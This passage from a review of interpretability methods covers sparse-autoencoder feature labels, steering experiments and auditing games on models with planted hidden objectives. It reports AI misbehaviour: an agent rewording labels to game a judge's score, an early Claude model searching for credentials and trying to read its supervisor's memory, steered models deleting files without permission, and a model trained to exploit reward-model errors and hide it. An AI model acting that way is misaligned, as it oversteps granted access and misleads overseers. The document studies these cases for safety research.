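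Even experts scored worse than both automated methods, which Parkhamchuk and Payne take as weak evidence that label scores have a ceiling. They suggest that the features themselves may cause this ceiling, because many have no clean one-sentence description. That may be true, but some of their other observations suggest a problem with the scoring. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent. In one run, the agent reworded its label 45 times trying to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. Rewording a label to suit the judge can therefore raise its score without any better understanding of the feature.

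The 2025 paper *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* notes that when a label scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the label is poor or the feature has no clear meaning.

### Labels that fit too many passages or too many features

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address the tendency of automatic labels to be too broad and to overlook that one feature may respond to several unrelated things. They score labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, and found that these closer comparisons reveal biases in existing methods. For example, the invented feature 4417 might be labelled "deception" but really fire on all news about accounting. If the inactive passages are recipes and football reports, a judge will still do well with the wrong label. A story about an honest bookkeeping error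 would expose the mistake.

A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label still leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. Ordinary label scores don't measure this overlap, because they test each label against one feature at a time.

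The 82.1% figure is probably too high for a typical SAE, because the earlier study concentrated on a few areas of grammar, where many features are bound to be alike. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more than these but did not test this. Shared labels do little harm when people are browsing features. They matter more when someone reports that "the deception feature" stayed inactive, because a dozen features may have that label or a similar one, and that result covers only one of them.

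### Features that miss relevant text

Even a unique and accurate label doesn't show how reliably the feature responds to its topic. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured that reliability without using labels, to avoid mistaking a bad label for a bad feature. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short passages that activate a feature and had it write ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they also included the automatic label in the prompt in early trials, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

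The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, raters looked at 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with genuine activating passages and passages written for other features, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine passages, so the failures were mostly due to the features, not the passages.

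Tian and colleagues found this small share, 6%, after excluding almost 80% of the features they sampled. The excluded features were rarely active or stopped firing when the passage was cut short. A feature for a model's own dishonesty might well be rarely active and depend on a long context, in which case the study's results would not cover it.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" fires instead of a general one such as "math". A "deception" feature might stay inactive on a case of insider trading for the same reason.

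This kind of sensitivity is also limited as evidence about safety, because the new passages imitate the feature's own examples. For feature 4417, they would be more stories about fraud, spies and phishing. The feature could respond to all of them and still stay inactive when the model misleads a user.

### Good scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good label score shows that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful with language. They then had a Llama model label 100 features from each SAE and compared the fuzzing scores.

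In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control condition that replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers, so a word's input was different each time it appeared. In small models, the trained version scored better, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a one-layer model. McCann also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on label scores.

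Labels can be correct even when a network's weights are random. Such a network still passes along information about which word is in its input, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop", and the label "the word stop" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept in the label, and even weaker evidence that the model uses that concept.

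### Better results with neurons

The most favourable recent results come from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and concern neurons. These are individual units of the model itself, so nobody has to train an SAE to find them. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

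- A judging model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's stronger activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write new text. This text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

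The 95% result is the least informative of the three, because random text is an easy comparison. The other two are harder to achieve with a vague description. They suggest that agents with enough room to experiment can write descriptions that capture much of what makes a neuron fire strongly.

It is less clear how much the weaker activations matter. Tigges and colleagues argue that they matter little, because removing the weakest 92% of activations on each pass made the predictions of the one model they tested only 2.9% worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on how much worse predictions could get to 23 open models. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons active, depending on size, compared with about 8% in Goodfire's test. Descriptions that cover only the strongest activations would miss more of what happens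 in such models.

The choice of test passages matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the Goodfire results but asked how well the descriptions would work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), on gibberish and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The question is reasonable because the behaviour that worries safety researchers often occurs in unusual conversations.

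Two posts by researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme give a mixed picture of how useful such descriptions are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons chosen partly by their automatic descriptions to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron that adds the name "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, although its automatic description doesn't mention the name.

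### Testing a label on text like its source

Researchers normally score a label on passages that the labelling model has not seen. This catches labels that merely list their examples, but the new passages usually come from the same collection of text, and often from the same range of strong activations. The label and the evidence for it then depend on the same choice of text, so a label written from web stories about fraud can earn a high score on more web stories about fraud.

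In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automatic labels and scored them. If a model wrongly associates two ideas when it writes a label, it may make the same association when it judges the label, so its score may miss the error.

Researchers can also judge new labels by comparing them with existing ones. Meng and colleagues trained a model to label features directly from their directions, then measured how often its labels agreed with those from Neuronpedia. The best version agreed 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the set of features. They state that agreement does not establish correctness. They had first filtered out the poor Neuronpedia labels, but the same language model did the filtering and judged the agreement, so its systematic errors could affect both steps.

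A better test uses text designed to prove the label wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that seem to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

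For the remaining features examined, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed all the tests. The tests were strict because they excluded any feature that depends on particular wording, even though a word like "wait" may well play some part in how a model reasons. Still, a label such as "reasoning" would have misled readers about most of these features.

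Ma, Liang and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical account of why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose that the model's activity during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a constant cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over k − 1 other directions. In any one of these directions, the varying part has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1). In their idealized SAE, the sparsity penalty λ reduces the strength in every direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

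For example, suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 varying directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8. The varying part has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, so most of it disappears. The theorem implies that, on average, at most about 5% of its squared size remains. The SAE has mostly recorded the cue, although the two parts were initially the same size.

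Real SAEs are more complicated than this account, which is meant only to motivate the experiments. But if deception also takes many forms and has a few stock phrases, an SAE may well find the phrases first. The "deception" feature on Neuronpedia that favours words like "investigators" and "shareholders" would be consistent with that pattern.

Anthropic also chose the features for its Claude Mythos Preview monitor by contrasting texts, but it used pairs of similar texts, which should rule out many shallow cues. The number of cues ruled out depends on how similar the texts in each pair were.

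### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose feature 4417 passes all these tests and is active on 90% of deceptive passages and 2% of others. On a balanced test with 100 passages of each kind, it would be active on 90 deceptive passages and two others, so about 98% of the passages that activate it would be deceptive.

In real use, deception is likely to be much rarer. If one passage in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 passages would divide up like this:

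| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive passages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other passages | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The feature is now active on 2,088 passages, of which 90 are deceptive, so activity means deception only about 4% of the time. Nothing about the feature has changed. In general, if p is the share of passages that are deceptive,

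P(deceptive, given that the feature is active) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

When p is this small, most activations are the false alarms counted in the second term. For even half of the activations to occur on deceptive passages, the feature could be active on no more than about 0.09% of ordinary passages, rather than 2%.

A 4% chance of deception is more than 40 times the starting rate, which is useful for deciding which transcripts to read, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model was deceptive in any one of them.

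This example also shows that a label's score can mislead, because it depends on how the researcher chooses the active passages for a detection test. If the researcher drew them at random from ordinary text, about 96% would have nothing to do with deception, and the label would score badly. The same label could score very well if the researcher drew them from the strongest activations and those happened to be the deceptive ones.

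An inactive feature looks more reassuring. Only ten of the 97,912 passages on which it is inactive are deceptive, or about 0.01%, compared with 0.1% of all passages. But this depends on the 90% hit rate. If that rate came from web text, and the feature catches only 20% of cases in which this model deceives its own users, it would miss 80 of the 100 deceptive passages. About 0.08% of the inactive passages would then be deceptive, so inactivity would be almost no evidence that a passage is honest.

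### The claim that a good label score supports

A good label score therefore supports a description, the second of the four levels of claim, but only for the kind of text and strength of activation tested. For feature 4417, a researcher could fairly write that the label "deception" predicts when the feature is strongly active on web text. If the test's inactive passages were close in topic to the active ones, the researcher could add that the feature distinguishes deception from similar subjects.

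A label score on web text doesn't support a causal claim or a claim that the model is honest. The two most important numbers for judging honesty are how often the feature is active when this model deceives people and how often it is active when the model does not, and the score measures neither.

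## Experiments that test whether a label predicts a feature's effect

Researchers test what a labelled feature does to a model's behaviour by strengthening, weakening or removing it and observing what changes. The effect often differs from what the label suggests, and is sometimes the opposite.

### Why a feature can respond to one thing and cause another

An SAE feature has a reading side and a writing side. Its activity depends on how far the model's activity x points along a reading direction eᵢ:

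fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a constant and σ sets small values to zero. When the feature is active, it adds fᵢ(x)dᵢ to the activity that later layers receive, where dᵢ is its writing direction. The passages given to a labelling model show what activates the feature, but they reveal very little about what later layers do with its contribution.

Gur-Arieh's team gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it makes the model write about war. The most likely explanation is that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that would be hard to guess from the activating sentences alone.

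*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested how often public labels from Neuronpedia fit a feature's effect. The researchers had a model continue openings such as "I think" while they strengthened either the labelled feature or one of two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the match, it recognised the match for about 24% of the features. Labels written from the output words that a feature favours did somewhat better, at 56%, but were worse at predicting what activates the feature. The test is noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a perfect label might score well below 100%.

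They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, either one label was more general than the other or the two described different parts of a larger pattern.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features which clearly reflect the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it a little has no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school". Another feature, in a late layer, promotes the word "hair" and can steer the model into writing fluent sentences about hair, although the words that activate it most are unrelated to hair. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three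 times better.

In the middle layers, most features scored low on both measures. Anthropic's SAE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a middle layer, so this could matter for safety work. But both measures depend on lists of individual words, and a feature could influence something as complex as deception without favouring any particular word.

### What the model's weights reveal about a feature

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied features' effects without example texts by calculating from the weights which output words each feature favours. They counted a feature as having a clear word-level meaning if its top ten words were spelled alike, the model represented those words as similar, and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models met all three criteria.

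That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. A feature can also fail the test and still be meaningful. For example, the Neuronpedia deception feature that favours "investigators", "regulators" and "Congress" would probably fail because those words look nothing alike.

Liu and Deng then measured the effect of removing features that had passed the test, using prompts where those features were active. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing the feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a similar-sized feature that had failed.

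Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word. Some change which earlier positions the current position attends to, and others change how much later positions attend to the current one. In the median comparison, removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. A label like "deception" may correctly describe the text on which such a feature is active without describing anything the feature does.

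### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about a model's internals into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request:

| Kind of claim | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
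|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activity at some layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing that activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing it affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

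Let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let h be the activity at the layer. The two are associated if p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that knowing h helps predict refusal. In an intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observed it.

A feature can easily predict a behaviour without causing it. Suppose an early layer detects the word "explosives", and this both activates a feature in a later layer and triggers a refusal by a separate route. The feature will predict refusal very well, but switching it off will not stop the model from refusing.

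A lead, the lowest of the four claim levels, needs none of this evidence. A description is an association, which is how Joshi and colleagues classify automatic labels. A causal claim needs evidence from an intervention.

Safety claims can involve more than one kind of claim. "The model does not deceive its users" concerns how it behaves across many conversations, but arguments for such a claim often contain a counterfactual. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a scenario it recognised as a test, a reader wants to know whether it would have misbehaved in that same scenario without recognising it. Anthropic's steering experiments made misbehaviour more common across a set of prompts, which is an intervention result. To answer the question for one conversation, researchers must also decide what to hold fixed, including the random draws that pick the model's words. Joshi and colleagues consider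 such answers exceptionally hard to obtain.

A strong association may not make a strong effect more likely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, using directions computed from contrasting examples, and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the examples were and how well steering worked. The arrangement of an SAE's directions may be a better guide. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other features' directions surround a given one partly predicts how much steering it needs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in absolute value. This could help researchers choose which features to test, but it doesn't show what effect a feature will have.

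### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

The best example of a misleading label in a safety assessment comes from Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in places it should not have looked, and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

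Anthropic reran this episode many times with the feature strengthened or weakened. Someone relying on the label would probably expect strengthening it to produce more risky behaviour and weakening it to produce less. In fact, both reduced the search for credentials:

- When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.
- When they weakened it, the model never considered searching the supervising program and pursued the task by ordinary means.

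In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misaligned behaviour, and stronger steering then reduced it as refusals took over.

The label also fits a second reading, that the feature works as a warning. This would explain the refusals, but it also predicts more risky behaviour when the feature is weakened, and risky behaviour decreased. Neither reading predicts all the results. An experiment that only weakened the feature would have seemed to confirm the obvious reading.

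Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. A small increase in the feature's activity makes the idea of the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it, while a large increase triggers refusal. As evidence, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion-related directions most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This offers limited support, because the similarity for the top three was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, and directions for similar emotions probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are probably not independent. The steering results do not depend on this explanation being right.

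They also make such a feature harder to use as an alarm. High activity could mean that the model is about to do something risky or about to refuse. A reviewer would have to read the transcript to find out which.

Even labels with a better basis than automatic ones can fail to predict a feature's effect. Anthropic derived its emotion directions from stories about characters feeling each emotion. Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and steering it towards frustration and paranoia made it take fewer. Few people would have predicted this from the names. It probably happened because the calmer directions made the model stop to deliberate less often before acting.

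### Similar reversals in small open models

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for effects of this kind by steering features at several strengths. In Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, they studied a feature with the label "AI self-disclaimer". It is active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They asked the model questions about its identity and counted the replies that contained a disclaimer:

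| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the "disclaimer" feature made disclaimers much rarer. At a strength of +500, the model instead wrote in the voice of a philosopher, claiming to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 replies at that strength were free of obvious repetition, so some of the change may reflect damage to the model.

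Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got cleaner text when they weakened a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B. Nearly 90% of the replies stayed free of repetition, and the share written mainly as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The share containing a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, so most replies still had both the disclaimer and the "we" voice, although the researchers describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer.

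It is unclear how common such switches are. A check of the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, partly because steering usually degraded the text before a switch could appear.

### Effects that change during training

A feature's effect can also change while its label stays the same. Anthropic found this when investigating why some kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview had become more common during post-training. The researchers cut off transcripts of misaligned actions just before the action, then had the model from before post-training and the final model each continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased the most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly.

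They then looked for features that could account for these changes, but found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had shifted. A feature's effect often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activity did not necessarily explain a rise in the behaviour it had promoted. In some cases, searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands explained more.

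This is a problem for the method Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked features by how much their activity had risen. Such a ranking can suggest which features to test, but a highly ranked feature may have little influence on behaviour, or its influence may have changed since the earlier snapshot.

### What steering cannot show

Steering shows that a researcher can alter a behaviour by changing activations along a direction, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Joshi and colleagues call the direction a "control handle", which may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model rarely uses.

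The strength of the steering is one reason to interpret these results cautiously. Steering usually adds the same amount at every token, including tokens where the feature would have been inactive. In the Qwen experiment, a strength of 500 was about a third of the usual size of the model's activity on the prompt and more than half of its usual size on generated text. When inhibiting evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered at every layer but used a strength of only about a tenth, because stronger steering produced odd outputs too often. The "unsafe and risky code" feature caused refusals at strengths well below those at which the text broke down, so the refusals were not simply a sign of a damaged model, but they may not occur at the feature's natural levels of activity.

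Researchers can partly address this by also measuring features without steering. Anthropic did this for the emotion directions and found that positive ones were more active before destructive actions than before cautious pauses in similar transcripts. This agrees with the steering result and makes it much more convincing. Researchers can also use Liu and Deng's method of removing a feature where it is naturally active, which takes away only what was there.

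Removing one feature can still give a misleading result, because others may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time, at moderate strength, without harming its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with meaningless codes. So even if a model behaves normally without its "deception" feature, that feature may still play a part in deception.

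Random directions can also damage a model's output. In the Qwen experiments, random directions that disturbed the model as much as the chosen features did reduced the variety of its vocabulary by about a third. The usual checks for repetitive or very short output can miss such damage. By contrast, *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates a model's activity instead of adding to it, found that rotation between two random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. Random directions evidently have larger effects in some experiments than in others, so each experiment needs its own control, like those Anthropic ran for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

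### Related evidence from attention heads and circuits

Two other studies from 2026 test causal claims about a model's internals. They concern attention heads and circuits, not feature labels, so they don't measure how often labels are wrong. But they show how a claim can pass several reasonable tests and still be too strong.

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that seemed to carry out particular tasks. One head in Qwen2.5 7B looked like a good candidate for adding clock times. It belonged to a group of five whose removal harmed time problems far more than other tasks, and the group's activity revealed the type of problem. Restoring the head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

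If the head carried the instruction to add, moving its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. When Quirke did this, the score of the addition answer rose by 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding score rose more, by 1.34, when both problems asked for the same computation, so the head seemed to carry general context from the other prompt, not an instruction to add.

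None of the heads tested this way clearly transferred a computation. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke could not show that the test would always detect a transferable instruction. A feature's effect could similarly depend on the prompts used to test it, which is a reason to repeat a steering experiment on very different prompts before making a general claim.

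A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers believe produces a behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a circuit in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to remove components and how to measure success, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 resulting analyses, 7,561 found a circuit.

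The two most common conclusions were that a widely distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour (41% of those 7,561 analyses) and that a small circuit in the late layers did (28%). Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement was about the circuit's size, and it fell to 27% when Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the analyses had found something real.

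The study covers one small model and one task, and the figures could be quite different elsewhere. Steering a labelled feature involves similar choices, such as the strength, the prompts and the SAE. Two analysts who each tried only one reasonable combination could honestly report opposite effects, one finding that the "unsafe and risky code" feature encourages risky behaviour and the other that the feature prevents it.

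## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

Auditing games test whether a feature's label can lead investigators to a problem they didn't know about. Steering can't test this, because it shows only how the feature affects a behaviour that researchers have already chosen to measure. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, called a model organism (a term borrowed from biology), and ask investigators who don't know what the behaviour is to look for it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often investigators find it with and without a particular tool.

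### A model trained to exploit its own grading

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used example. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer in whatever ways it had learned that reward models mistakenly score highly.

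*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the training. The training text in the first stage included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator has to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The cause is that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models.

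Four teams in the 2025 study tried to find the model's hidden objective. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. This result can't show how much the feature labels contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

A later experiment with AI auditors suggests that the labels were closely tied to the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. That would be much less useful in a real audit, where such documents might be extremely rare or not exist.

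### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does without a fixed list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation h, meaning the list of numbers at one token and one layer, in place of a word in its prompt. It then writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers. Training reduces the average squared error:

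L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always predicted h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

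L does not require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. This alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style. The descriptions are fluent because of this preparation, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

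### Why the descriptions contain invented details

Given a couplet about a man and a carrot, the verbalizer quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know exactly where the false details come from, but the design allows for them. The verbalizer is a complete language model that has to produce fluent text from one activation, without seeing the passage behind it. A wrong detail on the right subject can also help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, reconstruction got worse by more for true claims than for false ones, and by more for false claims related to the passage than for unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout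 training, so a better reconstruction score did not mean fewer false claims.

The researchers found two useful rules of thumb. Broad themes are more likely to be right than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be right than one that appears once. But they could test these rules only on claims about the input text, which can be checked by reading the text. The rules may work less well for claims about the model's goals and suspicions, which are mostly what an auditor wants to know about.

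### Success rates with and without the descriptions

For their own version of the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, partly because it did not know about the 2025 paper. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the documents about the fictional study. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports against a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match their own grading of 22 reports. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the work, gives the main success rates:

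| Training data the auditor could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% |
| All of it | Some successes | More successes |
| Only the first stage, including the invented documents | Search alone worked well | No benefit |

In a typical successful run without training data, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations, some of which referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. For example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA helped the auditor explain the habits but not find significantly more of them.

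An improvement from under 3% to at least 12% is substantial, but the choice of layer makes it harder to generalize. The researchers placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and Anthropic placed its NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 two-thirds of the way through.

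The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model organism, so it had been trained on the fictional study too. It might have written about reward-model bias partly because of its own training, rather than because the activation contained the idea. This possibility weakens the description as evidence of what the model was representing at that token. It would not matter to an auditor who only wanted to discover the secret, and a company auditing its own model could start from a copy in the same way.

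### Neurons as clues to what training changed

Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of their model organisms had backdoors, where a particular trigger causes the hidden behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly bad behaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data.

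Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately planted in models. This result can't be compared directly with the NLA success rates, because the targets and the task differed. It isn't a test of automatic descriptions alone, since Shone and Dunlap also selected neurons by their top-activating passages and by readouts of what the neurons contribute to the output.

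The comparison requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. A developer will usually have one, but an outside auditor may not. Narrow finetuning also tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activity, so a behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find by this comparison.

### How Anthropic checked the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6

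Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model with no deliberately planted behaviour. The researchers treated the descriptions as hypotheses and looked for other evidence.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language of the coming answer and rarely to any other.

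This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This search is the most convincing of their checks because the evidence came from outside the model and they could easily have found nothing.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature influences an output, supported this explanation.

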